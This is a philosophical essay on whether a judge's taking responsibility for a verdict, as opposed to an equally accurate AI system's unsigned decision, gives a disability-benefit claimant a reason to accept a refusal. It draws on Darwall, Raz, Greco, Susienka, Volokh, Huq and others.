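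This reply shows that Serena's assurance can give Henrik information that her belief alone does not. A tribunal member might likewise think privately that the claimant can probably cook, but refuse the claim only if she is sure enough to take away somebody's income. Her refusal is more informative than her private belief, however, because she applies the right standard. A system's verdict would be equally informative on this point if its designers had set it to demand the same level of certainty and tests showed that it did.

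In *The presumption of assurance*, Paul Faulkner (2021) notes that speakers lie and say things they can't back up, and argues that hearers' reason to believe comes from trusting what people tell them. But he adds that the same logic applies to beliefs based on evidence. If so, trust cannot be what makes assurance special.

Lackey seems to be right about truth. Once the claimant knows how reliable each source is, and that both apply the same standard, the member's commitment gives her no additional reason to think that she can lift a pan. But the objection doesn't refute McMyler's point that a commitment changes who has to defend the verdict. Evelyn may have as much reason as you do to believe that the shop is open, but no right to demand an explanation from your friend. Nickel attributes to John Turri some experimental evidence that people don't ordinarily think eavesdroppers have this right,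 but suspects that this reflects norms of privacy. So if taking responsibility gives the claimant a reason to accept the refusal, that reason probably lies in what the member owes her.

### Moral judgements

The claimant's case depends partly on the moral question of how much pain is too much. Philosophers disagree about whether we should believe moral claims on somebody else's word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides them into pessimists, who think there is something wrong with doing so, and optimists, who think it is no more problematic than taking someone's word about anything else.

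In "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), Alison Hills gave one explanation of what might be wrong with relying on someone else's moral judgement. She was willing to grant that a person can learn from someone else that an act is wrong, but thought that being told doesn't give the person moral understanding. Someone with moral understanding grasps why the act is wrong, and so can explain it in their own words and apply the reasons to new cases. Hills thought this understanding matters because it helps people act well for the right reasons.

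If Hills is right, a signature can't give the claimant what she most needs in order to see the refusal as fair. The reasons in the letter might, but in the example both letters contain the same reasons. The member could still help her by answering questions. She could ask why resting between steps counts as managing, and they might talk until she understood the justification or the member realised there was none. Someone who believed the signed letter without asking questions would be no closer to understanding than someone who believed the unsigned one.

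Sarah McGrath raised a different difficulty in "Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism" (2011). We can test a weather forecaster's reliability by comparing her forecasts with the weather. But we mostly have to use our own moral judgement to check somebody else's, so it is hard to establish that they are more reliable than we are.

McGrath's point limits what published error rates can show. A tribunal's error rate is usually the rate at which a higher body reverses its decisions. A reversal may well show that the tribunal was wrong about whether a claimant forgot to declare some savings, but it may show only that one panel disagreed with another about how much pain is too much. The example assumes that the member and the system go wrong equally often, but nobody could easily check this for the moral part of the question.

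This doesn't rescue the incentive account. A judge who loses L whenever a higher body reverses her has a motive to predict how that body will rule. With 400 at stake, she will be at least 95% sure that her verdict would survive, but she may privately think that she and the appeal judges expect too much of people in pain. Her stake would then be good evidence of the institution's opinion but poor evidence of what is reasonable.

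### Whether the hearer is still responsible

If a judge takes responsibility for a verdict, people who believe it might seem less responsible for their belief. Hinchman says something similar about telling. He thinks the speaker takes on part of the responsibility for the hearer's belief. He builds on a remark by J. L. Austin, who compared saying "I know" with making a promise and noted that a person who says it lightly may be responsible for getting others into trouble.

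Robert Paul Wolff set a limit to this in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970). He argued that people have a duty to take responsibility for their actions, which involves deciding for themselves what they ought to do. They may listen to advice, but they have to judge whether it is good. A passenger on a sinking ship may do as the captain says because confusion would be dangerous, but Wolff says that she is then making her own decision rather than obeying the captain's authority. Someone who lets another person's command settle the matter gives up her autonomy but is still responsible for what she does.

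Wolff was arguing against the authority of the state. Whether there can be reasons to submit to a decision without judging its merits is a separate question. His claim about responsibility is easier to accept than his claim about autonomy. A woman who knows she can't think clearly about her own brother may act responsibly by leaving a decision about him to someone else. She will have to answer for whom she chooses and for what she does on that person's advice, but she doesn't seem to have failed to take responsibility by not deciding herself.

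Suppose a local council official stops the council's meal deliveries to the claimant after reading that the tribunal found her able to cook. If a neighbour asks why he thinks she can cook, he can refer the neighbour to the tribunal, which has taken responsibility for that finding. But if the neighbour asks why he stopped the meals, he has to answer for himself, because that was his own act. The tribunal's finding may be a good part of his answer, but it would be a poor answer if he had seen her drop a full pan the week before.

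The tribunal's responsibility therefore reduces what the official has to prove, without reducing his responsibility for what he does. Nor do the two of them divide a fixed amount of blame, since both could deserve a great deal of it if the tribunal was careless and he ignored the pan. (Whether people feel less responsible when somebody else takes charge is a different matter, on which Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments are the usual evidence.)

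If the official had relied on the unsigned letter, he could still have pointed to the system's test results. But nobody would have taken responsibility for the finding that this woman can cook, so he would have to defend relying on it himself, just as he would if he had measured her grip with a gauge.

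## Why answering for a decision can be a reason to submit to it

Suppose the claimant has read the signed refusal twice and is still sure that the tribunal member is wrong. The signature gives her no extra reason to believe the verdict, so any reason it gives her to stop arguing must be of another kind. The need for disputes to end somewhere doesn't explain what the signature adds, because it is just as good a reason to stop arguing over the unsigned letter.

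Philosophers and lawyers have made at least four arguments that might explain why she has a reason to submit to a decision that someone answers for. Each has to show more than that a decision nobody answers for wrongs her. That wrong would give her a complaint about the unsigned letter, but it wouldn't by itself give her a reason to submit to the signed one, just as a shopkeeper's politeness doesn't give you a reason to buy anything.

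### Standing to make demands

In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson pointed out that if someone treads on your hand, it may hurt as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt far more. Strawson called resentment, gratitude and similar feelings reactive attitudes, because they are reactions to the good or ill will that other people show us. He contrasted them with the objective attitude, in which we see somebody as a problem to manage or treat. He thought we can fight someone we see this way, and even negotiate with him, but we can't quarrel or reason with him.

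The claimant can quarrel with the tribunal member, and if she gives way, she is giving way to a person. She has nobody to quarrel with about the unsigned letter, so she can only fight it or put up with it, and if she stops fighting, she may simply have run out of energy.

Stephen Darwall, a philosopher at Yale, developed Strawson's idea into a theory of authority in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). Suppose a man is standing on your foot. You could point out that you are in pain, which gives anyone who can help a reason to do so, and a bystander could point this out too. Or you could demand that he get off. Your demand gives him a reason to move only if you have the authority to make it, and he then has to answer to you if he ignores it. Darwall calls these reasons second-personal. Expertise alone does not create them, so although a dietician may know better than you do what you should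 eat, you don't owe her an explanation if you ignore her advice.

Applied to judges, the argument goes like this:

1. A verdict is a demand. The refusal requires the claimant to treat the matter as settled, whatever she thinks of it.
2. A demand gives someone a reason only if the person making it has the authority to make it of them.
3. A judge who claims this authority treats the losing party as somebody who can recognise a justified demand and hold herself to it. She can therefore ask for the justification.
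4. If the judge answers to her, the two of them are accountable to each other. She would be claiming a standing that she denies to the judge if she demanded answers but treated the verdict as a mere obstacle.

Darwall defends the general claims about demands and authority. The argument here goes further than his by applying those claims to verdicts and by inferring a reason to submit from mutual accountability.

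One of Darwall's own examples suggests the objection that authority over people does not bring a duty to answer to them. When a sergeant orders her soldiers to fall in, her authority to give the order gives them a reason to obey, but she doesn't have to explain herself to them. Darwall can reply that even the sergeant assumes her soldiers can see for themselves that the order is legitimate. On his view, the chain of command must then be justifiable to them as free and rational people.

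This seems right, but somebody other than the sergeant could provide the justification. Similarly, the claimant can demand a justification for the cooking test and for how the agency applied it to her, but it need not come from the person who decided her case. Darwall's account therefore gives her a better reason to want an answerable agency than an answerable judge.

Annette Baier's essay "Trust and Antitrust" (1986) helps explain what the losing party risks by submitting. Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. People we trust can betray us, because we depend on their goodwill and not just on their habits.

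A claimant who stops arguing gives up her case knowing that the verdict may be wrong. If the system made the mistake, she is disappointed, as Kant's neighbours were, but if the member was careless, he has betrayed her. The signed letter therefore exposes her to betrayal, which most people would find worse than disappointment. But someone who can betray her also owes her something, and she can claim an explanation and an apology if he fails her. Baier did not think trust was always good, since it also helps people exploit each other. She suggested, roughly, that trust is unhealthy if it would collapse once each side knew what the other was relying on.

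### Trading places

In "Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment" (2019), the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson start from the claim that the citizens of a liberal democracy are collectively responsible for the judgements made in their name. They conclude that anyone who judges should be vulnerable to judgement in return. A judge can then tell the loser of a case that we imposed these limits on ourselves, and that the loser happens to be the one who must answer to them. The loser can say that citizens run this process themselves, and that somebody else happens to be running it today. Neither could truthfully say this about a machine's verdict, because nobody can imprison a machine or take away the income it lives on.

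This comes closer to a reason for submitting. If the claimant sat on the tribunal, she would expect people who disagreed with her to let the matter rest eventually. It would be unfair for her to refuse to do the same when a fellow citizen is the judge.

Frank Pasquale, who reviewed the paper for Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, quotes its claim that role-reversibility has intrinsic value even if it doesn't improve accuracy. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson also think it is useful in practice because it helps decision-makers appreciate how serious the decision is for the person affected. For example, they think a jury trial acknowledges the human toll of judging, even when an official would have reached the same verdict, because jurors respond "as humans, not as officials".

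Pasquale connects the paper to *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the United States Supreme Court decided that a man was not entitled to a hearing before he lost his disability benefits. The Court weighed his interest in the money, the risk of error, the value of further safeguards and the burden on the government. Pasquale complains that courts using this approach often overlook what cutting procedures short does to a claimant's dignity. The claimant's two letters are equally likely to be wrong, so the approach gives her little reason to prefer one to the other. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can explain why she might still object to the unsigned one.

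Many judges, however, can't trade places with the people they judge. A citizen who works as an immigration judge will never face deportation. Pasquale says that anyone who dispenses justice must be eligible to be subject to the laws they apply, and the tribunal member meets this condition because she could injure her back tomorrow. To include the immigration judge, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could require only that judges be subject to the legal system as a whole. But the argument still works best between fellow citizens, because the judge couldn't tell a foreigner, who never had a vote, that "we" had imposed these rules on "ourselves".

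Role-reversibility also depends on who the judge is, not on what she does about her decision. Even if she refused ever to discuss the case again, others could still judge her. Role-reversibility may therefore justify preferring human judges without showing that taking responsibility for a decision gives others a reason to accept it.

### Power and shared vulnerability

Luís Greco, a Brazilian scholar of criminal law, concedes more than most critics of robot judges. In *Poder de julgar sem responsabilidade de julgador* ("the power to judge without a judge's responsibility", 2020), he first considers whether a computer could make good judicial decisions. He discusses the objections that computers can't make value judgements, that they discriminate, and that they give no reasons or only insincere ones. He concludes, in a passage Marco Edgardo Florio quotes in *Le declinazioni della Giustizia*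 (Comparative Law Review, 2024), that engineers can overcome these problems or that the same objections apply even more strongly to human judges. In the English version, *Judicial Power Without Judicial Responsibility*, he reluctantly accepts that we will have robot judges but firmly denies that they would be permissible.

This concession makes his argument useful for the benefit case, where the system is right as often as the tribunal member. As Florio presents it, the argument has four steps:

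1. Anyone with power over another person must be responsible for how they use it. Greco thinks this is a feature of morality in general and not only of law.
2. A judge can credibly assume responsibility only by sharing the condition of the person judged. The judge too must be able to suffer and lose, and must know that she will die.
3. A machine does not share this condition. It cannot understand what it is like to spend years in prison that nobody can give back.
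4. A robot judge would therefore have power without responsibility, however good its decisions were.

Greco draws on theology to support the connection between shared experience and credibility. An all-powerful God who allows suffering seems to have unlimited power without the responsibility that should go with it. Greco reads the Christian doctrine that God became human as a solution, because only someone who has shared human life can credibly assume responsibility for what happens in it. (In John's Gospel, Jesus says that the Father gave him authority to judge "because he is the Son of man", which can be read in a similar way.)

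People make a secular version of this argument when they complain that a politician who has never been poor has no right to cut benefits. They often mean that she doesn't know what she is doing, and evidence that she had made good decisions would answer that complaint. Greco can't mean only that, because he has already granted that a robot could decide well. He needs shared vulnerability to matter even when it doesn't change the verdict. The argument may give little reason to accept this to readers who don't already feel it.

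Another objection is that if nobody has free will, human judges aren't responsible for their decisions either, so a robot judge would be no worse. Greco replies that his argument relies on vulnerability rather than free will. The judge and the person judged share this vulnerability whether or not either could have acted differently.

But a baby is also vulnerable and can't take responsibility for anything. A judge must therefore have some ability that a baby lacks, and the objector may say that it is free will. Greco's best answer may be that taking responsibility means acquiring duties to explain and put things right. A judge could have those duties even if she did not ultimately deserve blame for what she decided.

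Greco also considers the objection that he has an old-fashioned faith in virtuous individuals, whereas modern liberal states rely on good institutions. He answers that a state has no original right to exercise power but gets that right from responsible individuals, so robot judges would separate power from its source. He argues that programmers, companies and consenting litigants can't fill the gap. However, citizens can authorise a tax without answering for every bill, so the fact that power comes from individuals doesn't show that an individual must be responsible each time a state uses it.

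*A impossibilidade jurídica do juiz robô* (2025), a Brazilian article based on Ronald Dworkin's theory of law, reaches a conclusion close to Greco's by treating every judicial decision as an act of political responsibility. Florio, who largely agrees with Greco, contrasts him with Daniel Pastor, an Argentine professor. Pastor thinks interpreting the law gives judges arbitrary power. He therefore regards computers' inability to interpret as an opportunity, and wants legislators to write laws that computers could apply without interpretation.

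Pastor's system would leave the judge little power to answer for, since the legislature would already have settled most outcomes. But it would remove judgement rather than automate it. Someone would have to specify in advance how many pauses a person may take and still count as able to cook. A claimant with a condition the legislature had not foreseen might then lose for a reason nobody had considered.

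Even if Greco is right that a judge must be responsible to have legitimate power, other things may be necessary too. The claimant could reject the unsigned letter for Greco's reason and still ask why she should submit to the signed one.

### Someone to bear the weight

Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that people can lose something when an AI system makes decisions about them, even if the system always reaches the same conclusions as human experts. She starts from Darwall's (1977) distinction between two kinds of respect. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's character or abilities, and people can fail to earn it. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person, and we owe it even to a swindler.

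Susienka thinks that judges and doctors have a particular duty to show recognition respect because of their relationships with defendants and patients. She argues that when a decision will change someone's life, they can show this respect only if someone bears the decision's moral weight, which means endorsing *this* judgement for *this* person while understanding what it will mean for that person's life. She thinks an AI system can't do this, and an official who merely reports the system's output doesn't. In both cases, she argues, the person is denied respect, even if the decision is correct. She distinguishes this problem from a responsibility gap, where the usual worry is that nobody can be held accountable for a mistake.

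Her account comes closest to what the claimant might say about the two letters. Only one comes from somebody who has decided that this woman, given her own pain and her own kitchen, can reasonably be expected to cook.

Susienka adds that people deserve a judgement about their own case, not a report about people who resemble them. As an objection to using statistics, this would also rule out many human judgements. A tribunal member who infers from a scan that the claimant can lift a pan relies on what other people with similar scans can do. But the member can also decide that the inference holds for this claimant, and stand by that decision.

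The claimant might accept all of this and still refuse to give in, saying that the member took her seriously but got it wrong. Susienka defends a right to a human decision, not a duty to submit to one, but her argument suggests a partial reply. People often continue a dispute because nobody has listened to them. If the member has considered the claimant's objections and still endorses the refusal, the claimant no longer has that reason to keep arguing, though she may still disagree.

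Susienka accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option, and that people who have suffered from biased courts might prefer it. She thinks the public should debate which decisions to reserve for humans.

Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, from the same volume of *Philosophy of AI*, discuss the dignity of the judge. They argue that nothing, including technology, can reduce a person's intrinsic dignity. (This is compatible with Susienka's argument, which requires only that people can fail to recognise that dignity.) They are more interested in the dignity of an office, which can grow or shrink. In their example, Cynthia, an appeal judge, is on her way to lunch when a stranger who doesn't know who she is spits near her feet. He has insulted her but hasn't lowered her standing as a judge.

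On their account, a judge's standing rests partly on independence and ritual, and partly on interpreting the law and giving reasons. If AI tools supply ready-made answers, judges may become overseers of a machine's output. The losing party might then have less reason to defer to them.

Tamez and Symons count the public's willingness to accept unpopular decisions as part of what constitutes the dignity of the office. To that extent, it would be circular to say that people should accept decisions because the office has dignity. Tamez and Symons could avoid the circularity by saying that judges earn respect by giving reasons. But the claimant's two letters contain the same reasons, so Tamez and Symons would need to explain why it matters who gives them.

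### A judge who signs without a thought

Suppose there is a third version of the claimant's letter. A tribunal member signed it, but he never thought about her case. He glanced at the first page of her file, marked it "refuse", and signed the letter once a clerk had filled in the reasons. He has been in the job for twenty years, and the decisions he makes this way are right as often as those other members deliberate over. If she demands an explanation, he will have to read the file and give her one.

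The cold judge works very differently from the way some senior judges say they do. According to Village Magazine, judges of the UK Supreme Court typically write their own judgments. One explained that an assistant might provide a chronology or an analysis of earlier cases, but that the judge would then consult the cases and documents directly. Does the claimant have any more reason to submit to the cold judge than to the system?

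The cold judge satisfies role-reversibility, because he could become disabled and face the same test. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson might say that he has ignored what this should have taught him, but he is still one citizen judging another. Pasquale also cites *Morgan v. United States*, known for the principle that whoever decides a case must have heard it. The judge falls short of that principle because he paid no attention, not because he could never be in her position.

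Greco's argument against robots doesn't exclude the cold judge either, since the judge is mortal and vulnerable and could credibly assume responsibility for the refusal. Yet Greco would hardly approve of him, since he says that a justice system that decides 280 cases with one click "acts as an administration". To condemn the cold judge, Greco would need to require judges to actually consider the people they have power over, as well as to be the kind of creature that can.

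A different objection to AI judges applies more directly to the cold judge. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that a system's output depends on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, rather than on the kind of rationale a valid judicial decision needs. The cold judge's decision did not rest on the reasons in the letter, because the clerk added them afterwards. Greco can't easily use this objection against the cold judge, because he set aside the worry about insincere reasons when he discussed machines.

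Susienka's argument counts against a cold judge as much as it does against the system. She writes that a life-changing decision about another person "ought not leave us cold", and a judge's signature doesn't show that he has endorsed refusing this particular woman's claim. The drawback is that her argument then separates judges who bear the weight of a decision from judges who don't, rather than people from machines. A busy tribunal may have few judges who bear that weight in every case, and the claimant can't tell from the decision letter whether hers did.

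Coldness can mean inattention or a lack of feeling, and inattention seems to matter more to whether a claimant has reason to accept a decision. Suppose one of his colleagues reads every file carefully and applies the test fairly, but feels nothing. Susienka might worry about this colleague too, but it is harder to say what the claimant has lost, since somebody did consider the case and decide it.

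Tamez and Symons think the cold judge's habits damage the dignity of his office, as incompetence and negligence do. They mention Richard Posner, an American appeal judge who retired partly because he disliked how his colleagues treated people without lawyers. But they link the harm largely to public trust, so one careless signature might do little damage if nobody found out.

The argument from standing gives a different result. The cold judge failed in his duty to the claimant, so she can resent what he did and demand an explanation from him. Strawson and Darwall can therefore condemn his conduct without treating him like the system, which she has no reason to resent. His carelessness still weakens her reason to submit. She gave way because she assumed he had considered her case, and he was counting on her not finding out that he hadn't. Her trust therefore fails Baier's test. But if she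 does find out, she can confront him, and he can read the file and then withdraw the refusal or stand by it for reasons of his own. We have assumed that nobody will do this for the unsigned letter.

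## The case that responsibility is not what earns acceptance

The arguments from standing and respect better explain why the claimant might object to the unsigned letter than why she should submit to the signed one. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered a reason to submit to decisions we disagree with, and it doesn't depend on anyone taking responsibility for them. If he was right, people should accept the judge who decides more cases correctly, even if that judge is a machine.

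### Authority as a service

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argued that the job of an authority is to serve the people it directs. This "service conception" has three parts:

1. An authority should base its decisions on reasons that already apply to those people. An arbitrator in a pay dispute, for example, should consider the contract and the work, and ignore what would suit the arbitrator.
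2. The normal way to show that an authority is legitimate for someone is to show that she would act on those reasons better by following it than by relying on her own assessment.
3. The authority's decision then takes the place of those reasons. She doesn't weigh it alongside them, since the authority has already weighed them.

The third part explains how someone can accept a decision without believing it. Two colleagues gain nothing by taking a dispute to an arbitrator if they reopen it whenever one of them dislikes the result. Raz therefore thought that even a mistaken decision can bind people. He allowed for a possible exception when the mistake is clear, meaning that people can spot it without reworking the whole question. For example, if you add up thirty numbers and only one of them has a decimal fraction, a whole-number total must be wrong, however small the error.

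Suppose the system decides 1,000 claims, refuses 400 and gets 50 wrong, and that 300 of the people it refused are still sure they qualify. Even if all 50 mistakes are wrong refusals, and everyone wrongly refused is among the 300, the other 250 are mistaken. A claimant who knows only that she is sure therefore has at most a one in six chance of being right. Whether or not anyone takes responsibility for the refusals, people in her position would make fewer mistakes by accepting them, and she would have a better reason to dispute hers if she knew something that most of the others don't, such as that the system never received her latest scan.

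Raz's test may be too broad, because it seems to give Darwall's dietician authority over what you eat. Raz later added the condition that acting correctly on the matter must be more important than deciding it for yourself. That may exclude the dietician, but it doesn't support the view that acceptance depends on the judge taking responsibility, since the claimant doesn't get to decide her own claim in either version of the case.

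In "Authority, Law, and Morality" (1985), Raz said that a directive can bind people only if it is, or is at least presented as, someone's view of how they ought to behave. This is harder to reconcile with the unsigned letter, because nobody at the agency holds the view in it. But the condition requires at most that the view be attributable to someone. The agency might meet it just by presenting the refusal as its own view, and nobody would have to defend the refusal or bear any consequences.

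### Competence

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor took a similar approach to machines. He thought we should let computers make decisions wherever that would better promote our goals and values. Weizenbaum had objected that computers are outsiders to human affairs, but Moor replied that an informed outsider can be competent. A visiting doctor may make better medical decisions than anyone in the community she visits, and a computer might be very good at treating infections even though it has never had one.

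Moor proposed checking competence by looking at a decision maker's record or at its justifications. When a decision has clear standards, such as which horse to back, it hardly matters whether a bettor who keeps picking winners can explain how. Justifications matter more when the standards are fuzzy, as in grading an essay, because nobody can compile an agreed record of right and wrong answers. Moor's example was MYCIN, a program that used more than 200 rules to advise doctors on treating bacterial infections. It could show why it needed a piece of information and how it had reached a conclusion, and in an early evaluation experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable. The cooking test has fuzzy standards, so Moor would want to read the reasons in the claimant's letters, which are identical.

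He rejected three general limits on what computers may decide:

- **Decisions that people want to make.** A computer might save many lives by making medical decisions that people would rather make themselves.
- **Decisions that people make better.** Some work is so dangerous or tedious that sparing people from it is worth a few more mistakes.
- **Decisions that people cannot override.** If computers drove more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever passengers took over, it might be better to stop passengers from taking over.

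The only decisions Moor would always keep from computers are those about our basic goals and values and their order of priority. A claimant might protest that anyone who decides how much pain is too much is ranking her comfort against public money. Moor could answer that the legislature has already ranked them and the system only applies the result. But the legislature wrote "reasonably" without specifying further, so a system that applies the same threshold to thousands of claims will in practice do much of the ranking.

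Moor did think that people's worries about computers came from concerns about responsibility. A computer can cause an outcome without being morally or legally responsible for it, so he thought people have a continuing responsibility to ask how competent it is and why they are using it at all. An agency could fulfil this responsibility by testing the system thoroughly every year, even if nobody there took responsibility for any particular refusal.

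### Opinions that persuade

Testing a system on fuzzy questions requires some way to score its answers. Volokh, in *Chief Justice Robots*, proposed a competition, which he named after John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average judges write opinions on the same cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who or what wrote them. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do. It needn't match the best judges, because it would be replacing ordinary ones. (For disputes about facts, Volokh would use cases in which the organisers know the truth, perhaps because decisive evidence turned up later.)

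Volokh values a judge's oath and sense of individual responsibility only as "means to an end", the end being fair and sound results at a reasonable cost. If a program produced such results without them, he would not think anything was missing. He also thinks we should want compassionate judgements rather than compassionate judges, and that a panel could score opinions for compassion too.

Volokh also suggests why people might overrate responsibility. Judges often rule in a single line because they don't have time to write more, so we have to rely on their character and oath. An AI judge has no character to rely on, so he expects it would have to give written reasons much more often. On this view, we rely on a judge's personal responsibility when we don't have her reasons. The claimant has the reasons in both letters, so the member's responsibility would add little.

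Volokh asks how anyone could say that a judge keeps persuading them but is bad at judging. The claimant, however, isn't on the panel, and the letter hasn't persuaded her. For her, the panel's approval is only evidence that the system is competent, so her reason to defer must come from something like Raz's argument. The panel may also share the system's mistakes, just as appeal judges may share a tribunal's view of how much pain is too much. Volokh trusts experienced judges to resist manipulation, but they can share a mistaken assumption without being manipulated.

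He concedes that public hostility to AI judges might be reason enough to reject them, even if it is irrational. He expects the hostility to fade, as opposition to in vitro fertilisation did.

### Thirty more wrong decisions

Preferring people to more accurate machines can lead to worse results. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) reports that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool that located defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to look were right far less often. *Robophobia* (Woods) says that we routinely make this kind of choice on the roads, in hospitals and in courthouses.

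In the original benefit case, the two letters were equally likely to be wrong. Suppose instead that the tribunal errs in 8% of cases and the system in 5%. Among 1,000 claimants, the tribunal would make 80 wrong decisions and the system 50. Choosing the tribunal for the sake of a responsible signatory would be justified only if having one were worth 30 more errors.

Let *h* be the average harm of a wrong decision and *s* the value to each claimant of having someone take responsibility for hers. The tribunal is the better choice only if

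1,000 × *s* > 30 × *h*

so *s* must be more than 3% of *h*. If a wrong decision typically costs someone £5,000, the signature must be worth more than £150 to each of the thousand claimants, most of whom would have got the right answer anyway. Many of them would surely prefer the £150.

Greco and Susienka might reply that responsible judgement isn't something to be traded for fewer errors, and that it matters to the 920 people whose cases the tribunal gets right as well as to the 80 whose cases it gets wrong. But the calculation already counts all 1,000. If no number of errors could outweigh having someone take responsibility, we would have to keep a tribunal that was wrong 40% of the time, which hardly anyone would want.

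Defenders could also ask who bears the errors. If the tribunal and the system make their mistakes independently, both would misjudge about 4 of the same people. That leaves 76 people whom only the tribunal misjudges and 46 whom only the system misjudges. Those 46 would have a real grievance if the agency switched to the system, but so would the 76 if it kept the tribunal. The system could also be more accurate overall and still leave more disabled people without money. This would happen if 50 of the tribunal's 80 errors were undeserved awards and only 30 were wrong refusals, while 45 of the system's 50 errors were wrong refusals. Volokh adds that one program may decide far more cases than any judge, so a single flaw could affect everyone with the same unusual condition, though the agency could at least correct it for all of them at once.

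A better reply is that responsible people correct their mistakes. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was refused federal housing help until, as Huq retells it, "one conscientious human being" looked into her case. If appeals corrected more than 30 of the tribunal's 80 errors and none of the system's, the tribunal would end up more accurate. But then responsibility would be useful because it improves accuracy, which is what Raz and Volokh would say. Appeals can also add errors, as Huq points out in Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* He imagines wealthy parents contesting low grades their children deserved, and fallible reviewers raising those grades.

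Huq examined four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for reasoned and individual treatment, and harm to others. He found that none supports a general right, and proposed "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes this as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

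The legal scholar Courtney Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, objects that such arguments depend on knowing what "better" is. People may not agree on which refusals were errors, as McGrath's point about moral judgements suggests. If nobody is sure how much pain is too much, the designers of a system usually have to choose an answer in advance and apply it to everyone, whereas a tribunal can reconsider the question in each case. Cox still thinks a general rule is probably right for self-driving cars. She also notes that Huq himself would keep machines away from morally charged judgements, but thinks this exception looks less secure now that machines can imitate moral reasoning.

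Her objection makes the 30 extra errors less certain, but some will still be plain mistakes, such as confusing two claimants with the same name. The signature would have to be valuable enough to justify those. The calculation also concerns which institution to set up. Someone could vote for the system because it makes fewer mistakes and still have one less reason to stop arguing when it refuses her claim.

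### Reasons without an owner

Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that an AI judge would lack a rationale even if it never made a mistake, and illustrates this with a Martian who can predict every word a human judge would write by tracking all the particles in the universe. The Martian takes over the judge's job and orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the Martian can only explain that, given where the particles were, a judge's printer would have produced that order. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably laugh and walk away, because this explains what would have caused the order without justifying it.

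Volokh would let the Martian attach a persuasive opinion. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that the opinion would have played no part in reaching the decision. He argues that the law often has no single right answer until a court gives one, so the answer gets part of its standing from how the court reached it. His requirement is modest, since even a judge who mechanically applies a bad rule has a rationale and would meet it. But he assumes that every AI system of the relevant kind works only by finding correlations, however advanced it becomes. Many current systems write out reasoning before they answer. That reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the answer, but it is harder to be certain that it played no part. Ebrahimi Afrouzi also admits that juries may be a problem for his view, because they don't explain their verdicts.

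Explaining a judgement is different from taking responsibility for it. Suppose a minister promises to stand behind everything the Martian decides and to compensate anyone it wrongs. Tom now has someone to blame, but he still doesn't know why he owes Chris ten shillings. Conversely, a simple program could follow a published points table and print every step, giving a complete and accurate explanation even if nobody took responsibility for the result.

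Cox shows that conscientious human judges can fail to give the "aligned" explanations that people demand from machines, in which the reasons that justify a decision are also the reasons that produced it. In her example, Turner sees an empty self-driving car speeding towards a crowded junction. She hacks it and swerves it into a cyclist, Primo, who sues her. Judge Mann must decide whether saving many people is a complete defence.

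The judge is torn equally between two theories of what he ought to do. Turner must pay under one, because people may not use someone's body as a mere means, but settled law plainly protects her under the other. The result under either theory is an obvious and serious mistake under the other. Cox argues that the judge can rationally flip a coin, but that it would be irrational to say so in his opinion, since the case is not a toss-up under either theory. If he announced the coin flip, he would be giving the one ruling he knows is wrong. He therefore rules for Turner and writes an opinion based on settled law, which is a good reason but only part of why he decided that way. Cox thinks the same problem often arises when a judge is more confident of one theory than the other.

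Her argument weakens the case for human judges from explanation, but Judge Mann can still take responsibility. He can defend the ruling on its merits, listen to criticism and regret the ruling if he comes to favour the other theory. If anything, someone's willingness to take responsibility seems more important here, because his reasons didn't settle the decision. A defender of the second premise could say that responsibility gives people a reason to accept a decision precisely when the other reasons aren't decisive.

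If Primo learned about the coin, he would probably feel cheated, however willing the judge was to defend the result. The judge asked him to accept one set of reasons while acting partly on something else. Primo might even prefer a court that openly flipped coins.

### Drawing lots

People sometimes accept the result of a public draw, although nobody chooses it. In January 2018, the two candidates for a seat in Virginia's House of Delegates were tied at 11,608 votes each, so an election official drew the winner's name from a bowl. The loser, Shelly Simonds, could have asked for another recount, but she conceded the following week. She had fought harder over the ruling that caused the tie, in which three judges counted an ambiguous ballot for her opponent, even though they had reasoned about it and put their names to their decision.

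One politician's concession is weak evidence, and she may have conceded only because she had run out of good options. Still, it shows that a person can stop disputing an outcome even when nobody claims there was a reason for it. A random draw is fair because it favours neither side, and if someone took responsibility for the result, people would suspect that it was rigged.

But drawing lots doesn't produce a judgement. The draw from the bowl decided which candidate got the seat without anyone judging who deserved it. This works when people have equal claims, or when nobody can tell whose claim is better. A disabled woman who lost her benefit in a draw would be furious, because there is a right answer about whether she can reasonably be expected to cook.

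In François Rabelais's comic novel the *Third Book* (1546), Judge Bridoye has decided lawsuits by throwing dice for decades, and a higher court has kept upholding him. When the court finally asks him to explain a bad decision, he says that his eyesight is failing and he must have misread the dice. It doesn't occur to him that he might have to answer for the verdict as well as for how he read the dice.

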